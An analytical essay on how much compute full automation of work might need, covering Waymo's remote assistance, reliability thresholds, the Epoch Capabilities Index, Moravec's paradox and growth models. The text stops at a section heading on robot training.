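A driverless taxi service can operate long before its cars can handle every situation, because people can help with the rest. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an assistant, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The assistants do not steer, and the software can reject their advice.

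We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much human work is left. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, four million miles a week is 200,000 hours of driving. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock supply about 11,800 hours, or 6 percent of that, including time spent waiting for requests. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo told the US senator that requests per mile had fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers, but it gave no figures. The six other companies he asked gave none either, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so outsiders cannot tell how often the cars need help.

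Companies can also choose not to handle rare cases. In May 2026, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Governments can also remove the need to handle some cases, such as driving through a disaster area. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can declare a zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

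None of these solutions works for a hard task. If AI cannot perform heart surgery, surgeons have to do all of it, and the hours they spend grow with the number of patients. Refusing the work means patients go without surgery. Rare cases and hard tasks differ in how easily other output can make up for what is missing. Rides are good substitutes for one another, so a taxi company that turns down 5 percent of trips can still expand the other 95 percent as much as it likes. Whole tasks are usually poor substitutes for one another, which makes them weak links in Jones and Tonetti's sense.

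This difference narrows when people have to handle the rare cases. Remote assistance is then a small task of its own, and it could become a bottleneck if every industry needed a lot of it. But the share of the work that people do can keep falling as the machine improves, and in the case of driving, many people already have the skill needed.

Handing over also requires the machine to recognise when it needs help. Suppose a car cannot handle one situation in a thousand, but notices nine-tenths of these and safely stops or asks for help. Only one situation in ten thousand then ends in failure. This adds a nine of reliability without teaching the car any new skills. Getting the same improvement by learning the missing skills would take a million times the compute in the quantization model with α at 0.4. The cars that entered the closure near Burlingame apparently did not recognise the situation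 in time, so remote help was of little use.

Human helpers also have limits. *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident at the scene of a shooting in Austin, where remote supervision was poorly suited to an urgent problem. Help works best when the task can wait. A car can usually stop for a few seconds on a city street, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous.

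These workarounds make full automation harder to define. If AI must handle every rare case to count as able to drive, one extra nine of reliability at α = 0.4 would take a hundred times more compute than Davidson's entire gap. If it only has to be as reliable as a person, the requirement is much lower, since human drivers also fail in rare cases. The requirement can be lower still for a company that relies on remote assistants.

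### When one rare case blocks the whole task

Sometimes a single failure does so much harm that the rare cases decide whether anyone can use the machine at all. A simple calculation gives the highest failure rate that a company or regulator could accept, beyond the rate at which people already fail:

acceptable failure rate = saving per use ÷ harm per failure

If a machine saves $10 each time and a failure costs $10 million, it can fail at most once in a million uses. If a failure costs $1 billion, the limit is one in 100 million. With α at 0.4, those two additional nines of reliability would take a trillion times as much compute. Unless developers find another way to prevent the failures, the rare cases in effect make this a hard task, and people have to keep doing all of it.

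Cruise lost its driverless business in San Francisco in much this way. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a human operator. Waymo's freeway ban is a milder example. Closures and police traffic breaks make up a small part of freeway driving, but California barred Waymo's cars from all of it while letting the city service continue.

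Permission was the immediate obstacle in both cases. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to convince the DMV that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. More compute might help it train a better model, but showing that the model is reliable also takes test driving. As a rule of thumb, to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a given distance, a system must drive about three times that distance without a failure. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have a serious-injury crash about once in 4.8 million miles, so a new system would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse. Showing a failure rate ten times lower would take ten times the distance, however little the training costs.

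## Whether general capability lifts easy and hard tasks together

The main argument against a wide compute gap is that a single leading AI model can do many kinds of task. One model now writes software, solves mathematics problems, reads charts and operates a computer, and a model that beats its rivals at one of these usually beats them at the others too. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in one underlying ability, called general capability. If so, whatever makes a model better at easy tasks should also make it better at hard ones, and AI that can do a fifth of all work may already have most of what it needs to do the rest. If every task instead needed its own system and its own long training run, the last ones could take an enormous amount of compute. Waymo, for example, spent years building a system that can drive and do little else.

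There is good evidence that models differ mainly in one ability. But much less follows about the compute gap than one might expect.

### What benchmark scores have in common

Epoch AI took 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas, and compared how each pair ranks the models tested on both. The median rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same area and 0.68 for benchmarks in different areas. A model's rank on one benchmark is thus almost as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark in a different area as to its rank on another in the same area.

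Part of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, which raises correlations even if models from the same year have quite different strengths. Epoch AI notes this limitation, and also that many pairs of benchmarks have few models in common.

Researchers can also analyse all the benchmarks at once. Principal component analysis combines the scores into a few weighted sums, or components, that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early example, the "observational scaling laws" that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed in 2024. They derived these laws from existing models instead of running expensive training experiments. A handful of components explained much of the variation in benchmark performance, and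 within certain model families the components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variation. It gave similar positive weights to graduate-level science questions, programming, video games and computer-aided design, so it looks like a measure of general capability. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out multi-step tasks but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. Most of them were Anthropic's Claude models, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness". The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce.

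The data may make AI capability look more one-dimensional than it is. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which tends to strengthen existing patterns. It also included only models with at least eight scores. That rules out narrow systems like AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person but could do nothing else.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts general capability on a numerical scale. Ho and colleagues developed the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how sharply scores rise as models improve:

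expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. More capable models approach 100 percent and less capable ones approach zero. A computer adjusts the capability and difficulty estimates together until the expected scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, but models that took both an older test and a newer one link the two. These links allow comparisons between models released years apart, even if no single test is useful for both.

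A single number for each model's general capability explains its benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. It also predicted the length of software tasks that a model can complete. Some of the errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than expected at recognising locations from images.

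The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Globaia, a website that plots Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

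We can roughly convert these points into compute. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, in which the developers had used the same methods and data at several sizes. On average, capability followed this line:

capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + a constant for the quality of the algorithms

A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 to capability on the paper's original scale. GPT-5 was 0.84 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale and is 20 points above it on the index. A tenfold increase therefore adds about 9 points to the index. By this conversion, the top score has been rising as if effective compute grew by one and a half orders of magnitude a year. Davidson expected human effort and investment alone to add half an order of magnitude a year.

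The conversion depends on a few small families of older models. Some of the recent gains also come from inference compute, since Epoch AI uses each model's best result across settings such as reasoning length. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of ECI scores, as they do with IQ, so a 10-point rise near the top need not be the same improvement as one lower down.

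The index also gives an idea of how much models specialise. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A six-point difference corresponds to four or five times as much compute, far less than Davidson's factor of 10,000. But developers have invested heavily in both mathematics and software, so this may understate the differences across the whole economy.

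### Scores can rise together while the gap stays wide

Suppose that general capability explains everything. Success on each task depends only on a model's capability and the task's difficulty, and capability rises with the logarithm of compute. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success on every task by ten. The formula for the expected score then becomes:

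chance of success = C ÷ (C + Cᵢ)

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and Cᵢ is the training compute at which a model succeeds at task i half the time. We can set Cᵢ to 10³² FLOP for an easy task and 10³⁶ FLOP for a hard one, matching Davidson's estimates for 20 percent and full automation. We can put a third task halfway between them.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Easy task | Middle task | Hard task |
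|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10³³ | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10³⁴ | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 10³⁵ | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| 10³⁶ | 99.99% | 99% | 50% |

More compute improves success on all three tasks at every step. The models also rank in the same order on all three, so the rank correlation between any two tasks is exactly 1. Yet the hard task takes 10,000 times as much compute as the easy one to reach the same success rate. Requiring 99 percent success instead of 50 raises the compute needed to 10³⁴ FLOP for the easy task and 10³⁸ FLOP for the hard one, so the gap is still a factor of 10,000.

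Correlations cannot reveal a gap like this because they ignore how hard each test is. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models on each test. Principal component analysis first subtracts each test's average score, which removes the difference between easy and hard tests. Scores can therefore rise together however wide the gap is.

Real models also draw on a common ability across tasks but do better on some than others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 89.3 percent on a test of operating a computer, 74.2 percent on the very difficult academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and 41.3 percent on the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Scores can differ widely even within one subject. According to Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 mini solved 78 percent of problems modelled on a mathematics competition for school students but 19 percent of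 FrontierMath, a harder mathematics benchmark.

The GPT models in Finnveden's extrapolation improved on every benchmark as they grew, but some benchmarks needed far more compute than others. Davidson's estimate already allowed for this pattern.

The table also shows why poor results on hard tasks are weak evidence against general progress. When compute rises from 10³² to 10³³ FLOP, success rises by 41 percentage points on the easy task and by less than a tenth of a point on the hard task, even though the odds of success rise by the same factor on both. A test with a hundred questions would probably not detect the improvement on the hard task. Someone tracking only that task would see years of failure and then sudden success.

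### What would make the gap narrow

If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the width of the gap is a simple ratio:

gap in orders of magnitude = spread of difficulty ÷ rise in capability per tenfold increase in compute

The spread is the difference in difficulty between the hardest task and a task at the 20 percent mark. At Ho and colleagues' average of 0.39 per tenfold increase, a gap of four orders of magnitude implies a spread of about 1.55, roughly one and a half times GPT-5's 1.05 lead over GPT-4. If the spread were half as large, the gap would be only a hundredfold.

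Nobody has measured the spread of difficulty for paid work, but Ho and colleagues estimated difficulties for benchmarks and found that the hardest were well beyond the models of 2025. They think these estimates are somewhat too high, because almost every model did badly on the newest tests, and it is hard to tell a difficult test from an impossible one when all the scores are near zero.

The gap would also be narrower if capability rose more steeply with compute. Based on the steepest slope among the three LLaMA families, crossing a spread of 1.55 would take about 2,300 times as much compute. Based on the shallowest, it would take about 400,000 times as much. The newest family, LLaMA 3.1, had the shallowest slope, so these few models don't suggest that the relationship is getting steeper. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the slopes differed.

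Better algorithms do not necessarily reduce the ratio of the compute needed for hard tasks to that needed for easy ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. If easy and hard tasks both come to need one-sixth as much compute, AI can do both sooner, but the ratio stays the same. It shrinks only if algorithms help more with hard tasks, for instance by making capability rise faster as compute increases.

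The remaining possibility is transfer, where learning one skill reduces the compute needed to learn others. Suppose first that there is no transfer, so AI has to learn every skill separately, and that each skill takes the same amount of compute. If 100 skills cover the first fifth of paid work and 400 more cover the rest, full automation takes only five times as much compute as automating the first fifth. But specialised work may involve many more rare skills. If the rest of the economy needs a million more skills instead of 400, full automation takes about 10,000 times as much compute as the first fifth. If learning the first 100 skills made each later one take a thousandth of the compute, that multiple would fall to 11.

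### One ability or many

Benchmark scores don't clearly show how much improvement on some tasks transfers to others. Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it get better results everywhere. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of the abilities at once.

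Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. Its models became very good at this without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data and practice environments for particular industries, and they would have less reason to do so if general improvements were enough. Still, some of that specialised training may carry over to other tasks.

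If the world is closer to the contingent case, progress can continue as long as developers keep finding the right data and have enough compute to use it. A shortage of data would then be part of what stands in the way of full automation. A larger model would not make up for having no record of how, say, a loss adjuster inspects a flooded house.

The history of AI has examples of both worlds. Programmers once built separate systems for translation, summarising and answering questions, and then language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook many of them. Games went through a similar change. AlphaStar was built specifically for StarCraft II, whereas Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best general models of 2026 went in six months from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its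 base difficulty. It is unclear how much developers trained the models on such games.

Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, are a more recent example of one model with very different skills. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and made substantial progress on robotics evaluations. A forecaster who had placed each of these skills separately in a long tail would probably have expected them to arrive much further apart.

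These successes make transfer more plausible, but people notice what a model can do more readily than what it still cannot. Benchmarks have a similar bias. A test can't be used to compare models if they all score zero or all score 100 percent, so most tests in use are ones that current models can partly solve. Their tasks therefore cluster near the level of difficulty that current AI can handle, which probably makes the spread of difficulty look smaller than it is for paid work.

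Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that most benchmarks consist of easily graded tasks and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. They instead had AI do tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee.

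This result gives some support to both sides. The models that led on Epoch AI's office tasks were also among the best on ordinary benchmarks, as one would expect if general capability matters for real work. But the best general models still fell short of a competent employee. The tasks might be harder versions of what benchmarks measure, in which case further general progress should be enough. Or they might require something benchmarks don't measure, such as knowing what the organisation wants.

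Most benchmarks are also poor evidence about physical work. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a simulated robotics test, which suggests that some of its ability carries over to physical work, but a simulation omits much of what makes real objects hard to handle. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks people do on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs.

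A better test of transfer would use tasks unlike anything in a model's training. If general capability predicted success on those tasks too, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI proposes such a test but notes that outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell which tasks qualify.

Davidson objects that the brain-size argument treats intelligence as one-dimensional. This objection would still apply even if a single ability explained every difference between AI models, because benchmark correlations support a common scale only for comparing AI models with each other. Some of the tasks that are hardest for machines may be easy for almost any adult, so the range of difficulty could be far wider for machines than for people.

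## Moravec's paradox and how well it predicts

Moravec's paradox is the best-known version of the idea that machines struggle with things almost any adult can do. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". If this pattern holds across the economy, the long tail may mostly be work that many people can learn, such as fixing a leak under a sink.

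In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traced the idea to a shock in the early 1970s. Programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

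### Three claims under one name

People use "Moravec's paradox" for three different claims. The difficulty claim is that a task's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of its difficulty for machines, or even that tasks harder for people are easier for machines. The computation claim is that perception and movement take more computation than reasoning. The evolutionary claim is that skills that evolved earlier are harder to copy, because natural selection has had longer to improve them.

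Only the computation claim directly implies a compute gap. For example, evolution may have found a clever way to control a hand that engineers would struggle to discover but that would take little computation to run.

Moravec based the computation claim on the retina, which detects edges and movement about 10 million times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes over a billion instructions a second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave ten trillion operations a second in Moravec's 1988 estimate and about 100 trillion in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000). Computers looked powerful in the 1950s because people compared them with human arithmetic, at which the brain is extremely inefficient. Moravec calculated that a brain with its neurons rewired into arithmetic circuits would have outperformed those computers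 by a factor of a million.

The computation claim has a mixed record as a forecast. In 1991, Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots to need a billion operations a second and to be cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. High-end personal computers reached that speed around 2000, but by then Moravec had raised the requirement to five billion. Moravec (1998) had already called the lack of household robots the one big exception to the success of the 1988 book's near-term predictions. A single H100, a widely used AI chip, now performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's higher estimate for the whole brain, but robots that cook and clean bathrooms are still not ordinary household products.

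The computers available to robot researchers became about a thousand times faster during the 1990s, which helped robots begin to map and navigate unfamiliar offices. But either Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power were far too low, or robots also lacked something else.

### Erdil's reconstruction

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) develops the evolutionary claim using an estimate of the brain's computing power. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each does roughly one multiplication and addition when it fires, and fires between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

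Storing the strength of every connection in the brain would take about 100 terabytes. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each (Erdil gives 400 megabytes). The genome is therefore over 100,000 times too small to store the connection strengths. Erdil concludes that genes can specify only the brain's general structure, its learning method and some basic instincts, and that people learn the rest during their lives. By the age of 30 a person has lived for about a billion seconds, so this learning takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

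Recent frontier training runs already use more compute than that, about 10²⁶ FLOP according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. AI models also learn from far more data than any person sees. Erdil argues that if their algorithms were as efficient as the brain's, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must still have better algorithms for some tasks.

Differences in algorithms can produce a compute gap. Suppose AI learns language as efficiently as the brain does, but learns to handle objects 10,000 times less efficiently. If a language skill and an object-handling skill take a person the same amount of learning, the second would take AI four orders of magnitude more compute, a difference as large as Davidson's whole gap. A better algorithm for handling objects could close this gap without more compute.

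Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it brought little benefit while other members of the species were bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much.

This gives a way to forecast automation. Nearly everyone should be about equally good at a skill that evolution has perfected, and people will think of it as easy, but they should differ widely in skills it has not perfected, such as mathematical research. Erdil therefore expects tasks to be automated earlier when the best people are much better at them than the typical person with the same amount of training.

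The weakest step is the inference from the size of the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from the same limit but concludes nearly the opposite, that most animal behaviour is innate and the genome stores the wiring for it in compressed form. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of a spider, which can build a web soon after birth. If people also inherit much of their ability to see and move, a lifetime's learning understates the compute needed to learn these skills from scratch. The estimate of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP would then be least reliable for the tasks thought to be hardest for machines.

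Variation between people is also an ambiguous signal. The best violinists play far better than typical ones with the same amount of practice, which would suggest that violin playing will be automated early. Erdil calls variation one signal among many and admits that it does not always work.

### How the forecasts have done

In December 2024, Erdil published a list of tasks to expect earlier and later, so we can compare it with almost two years of events.

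| Work | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science | Earlier | AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Software engineering | Earlier | One of AI's strongest areas |
| Writing, music and digital art | Earlier | AI produces all three, but quality is hard to score |
| Remote parts of senior management | Earlier, mainly by making managers more productive | AI helps with analysis and planning; people still hold the jobs |
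| Plumbing, car repair and surgery | Later | People still do almost all of the manual work |

The predicted order looks right so far. The successes in mathematics are especially impressive. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, take them as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. But this was not a very demanding test, because many theories would have produced a similar list. OpenAI had released the first reasoning models three months before Erdil's article, and language models were already much better at writing code than robots were at fixing pipes.

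Driving fits Moravec's paradox less well. Erdil expects any job with high demands on perception and movement to be difficult to automate, yet Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. One could reply that driving uses only a few controls and doesn't require finger dexterity, and that Waymo needed more than a decade. But the forecast would then depend on which movements a job requires, which can't be determined from evolutionary age.

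Vision is also hard to explain with Moravec's paradox. Erdil says that programs matched people at outlining the objects in a photograph in the 2010s, before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. Sight is far older than language and has faced much stronger selection, so a theory based on evolution alone would predict the opposite order. Erdil's theory also holds that abundant training data makes a task easier to automate, which may explain the exception but makes the theory harder to refute.

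Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, extends Erdil's approach to the whole US economy. Three AI models scored about 19,000 job tasks on variation between people, availability of data, tacit knowledge and the brain's algorithmic advantage. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. Exposure generally rose with wages. If this is right, AI could automate tasks that account for a large share of pay while most manual workers still have their jobs.

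Schaal notes that this order matches Erdil's predictions, but the match does not test whether the theory is true, because the scores measure the factors that should matter according to the theory. The instructions given to the models used software as an example, which may also have influenced the scores. The scores for tacit knowledge were negatively correlated with those for the other three factors, which casts doubt on combining all four into a single scale.

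### Whether anyone had tested the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody had tested the paradox, and that it mainly reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the easy ones are trivial and the hard ones show no progress. They focus on tasks that are hard for people or for machines, but not for both.

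This selection can produce the paradox even when human and machine difficulty are unrelated, as they would be with 100 tasks of each of the four kinds. If researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both and those that are hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, and the correlation becomes perfectly negative.

The labour market selects tasks in a similar way, however. Employers seldom pay people for work that a cheap machine does well, and people rarely earn a living from tasks that nobody can do. Paid work therefore includes many tasks that people can do but machines cannot. The paradox could describe the remaining jobs fairly well even if it is false as a general law about intelligence.

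Several studies from 2026 directly compared which tasks are hard for people and for machines. Wang and colleagues gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five types. They measured difficulty by how long people took to answer correctly and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within each type, puzzles that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. When they pooled all five types, the correlations became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

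The reversal rests on only five types of puzzle, all simple enough for both sides to solve reliably. Other tests found that human and machine difficulty usually go together, with exceptions:

- In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, 76 percent of the tasks rated hard for people were also hard for agents. So were 44 percent of those rated easy for people, often because they required precise timing or checking information in several forms.
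- *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six cognitive tasks. Difficulty was positively correlated across the tasks, and more strongly for better models, but the models were very poor at mentally rotating objects.
- *CogToM* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's thoughts and feelings. Model accuracy mostly rose with agreement between human experts, but on a few tasks the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30 percent.

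Human difficulty is therefore a useful guide when comparing tasks of the same kind, but can be badly misleading when comparing tasks of different kinds. Many of the exceptions involve space, timing or perception, as Moravec would have expected. The results contradict the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines.

These studies count less against Erdil's version, because Erdil rejects the view that human and machine difficulty are unrelated and argues that evolution merely obscures the connection. None of them tests the more distinctive prediction that tasks on which people differ widely will be automated first.

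Narayanan explains AI's uneven progress differently. AI does well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and success can be checked quickly, but it cannot write millions of legal arguments and get an immediate, accurate verdict on each. Reasoning in open-ended settings also requires common sense, which may depend on the older abilities that Moravec treated as separate.

The two explanations differ on management. Erdil expects much of it to be automated early because it is new in evolutionary terms and people vary greatly at it, though he warns that data is scarce. Narayanan's explanation implies that it will be automated late because it is open-ended and feedback is slow. When Epoch AI's staff tried models on their own office work, none met the standard for an employee, even as AI was solving famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Feedback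 thus explains the pattern at least as well as evolution does. But Narayanan also doubted that AI could soon match experts at scientific research, and the results in mathematics contradict part of that doubt.

Narayanan also warns against assuming that robots will keep performing poorly, because computer vision once looked just as difficult. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning, the method modern AI uses, by the 1980s. Performance at recognising objects then rose dramatically around 2012, once researchers began training on graphics chips. This episode is good evidence that a lack of compute can hold back progress on an old skill, and it also shows how quickly such a shortage can end.

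### Putting the paradox into a growth model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can eventually do every kind of work. For each kind, people and computers are interchangeable at a fixed rate:

work done = hours of human work + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one hour)

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if growth cannot continue without more of it, as with producing energy. Other work is supplementary, which may include the arts and hospitality. As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages settle at the value of the compute needed to replace a worker, while total output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. On this account, rapid growth does not require AI to automate every supplementary task.

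Marc Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds the computation claim to this model and finds an 80-year delay between cognitive and physical automation. Bara assumes that replacing an hour of work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. In the model, workers receive half of all income during the delay.

Since the example has the same amount of human labour in both tasks, the delay depends on only two things:

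years between them = ln(physical compute per hour ÷ cognitive compute per hour) ÷ growth rate of compute

A ten-million-fold increase takes 81 years at a continuous growth rate of 0.2, or about 22 percent a year. Neither compute requirement is convincing.

The physical figure is about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, nearly 30 times the top of Erdil's range for the entire brain, though within Restrepo's higher range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Bara supports it with a range for robot control attributed to Erdil's article, but the article contains no such range. A plumber does the job with one brain, so a robot would need 30 brains' worth of computation only if its algorithms were much less efficient than the brain's.

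Bara's cognitive figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP is far too low. According to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, needed that much to write one reply of about 400 words. Most professionals produce more than a page's worth of thinking in an hour. Ostrovsky gives the same figure for a typical chatbot response in 2026 and adds that agents use substantially more. At Epoch AI's estimate of 200 billion FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word), an agent that processed a million tokens to replace an hour of work would need 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 2,000 times Bara's figure.

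The growth rate is also low by recent standards. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Changing these inputs greatly shortens the delay:

| Cognitive FLOP per hour | Physical FLOP per hour | Delay if compute grows 22% a year | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Bara) | 10²¹ (Bara) | 81 years | 18 years |
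| 2 × 10¹⁷ (a million tokens) | 10²¹ (Bara) | 43 years | 9 years |
| 2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ (top of Erdil's brain range) | 26 years | 6 years |
| 2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ (bottom of Erdil's brain range) | 3 years | Under 1 year |

The million-token figure is only an illustration, and growth of 2.5-fold a year may not last for 18 years. Even so, the delay could be anything from a few months to most of a century, so the model gives no useful forecast until someone measures its inputs.

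The dates also depend on a unit error. Bara first gives the world's AI capacity as 10²² FLOP per second, then uses the same number as the total for a whole year, which contains about 30 million seconds. The per-second figure is the correct one, since The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) implies roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per second. Correcting the error moves physical automation in the example from year 92 to about year 6, even if Bara's other inputs stay the same.

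On the other hand, the example has only a billion hours of labour a year, or half a million full-time workers. With half a billion workers, the corrected date would be about 40 years away at Bara's growth rate, or nine years away if compute grew 2.5-fold a year.

The model's general result still holds after these corrections. If a bottleneck task, whether physical or cognitive, needs more compute than the economy will ever have, people will keep doing it and keep a share of income. Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of compute could automate because of limits on energy or reaction time. But physics does not rule out automating physical work such as plumbing, since a plumber already does it in real time on the energy from a few meals.

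Bara's figures are for running AI, so they do not measure Davidson's gap in training compute. Restrepo distinguishes between two paths to full automation. In the first, engineers know how to automate a task but have to wait for enough compute, so the tasks that need the least compute are automated first. In the second, compute is plentiful and a task is automated once someone finds the right algorithm. A single chip can already perform about as many operations per second as Erdil estimates the brain does, so the second path seems to describe physical work better, at least when it comes to running the AI.

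## Dexterous robot skill and whether it lacks compute or data

No robot can do a plumber's job, and computing speed alone does not explain why. Robots might need much more training than developers have given them, in which case physical work could add to the compute gap, which Davidson estimated for cognitive tasks only. Or they might lack data, because nobody has recorded skilled manual work on anything like the scale of written text. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 points mainly to a lack of data, although large general-purpose models have started to make up for part of it.

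### How developers train a robot

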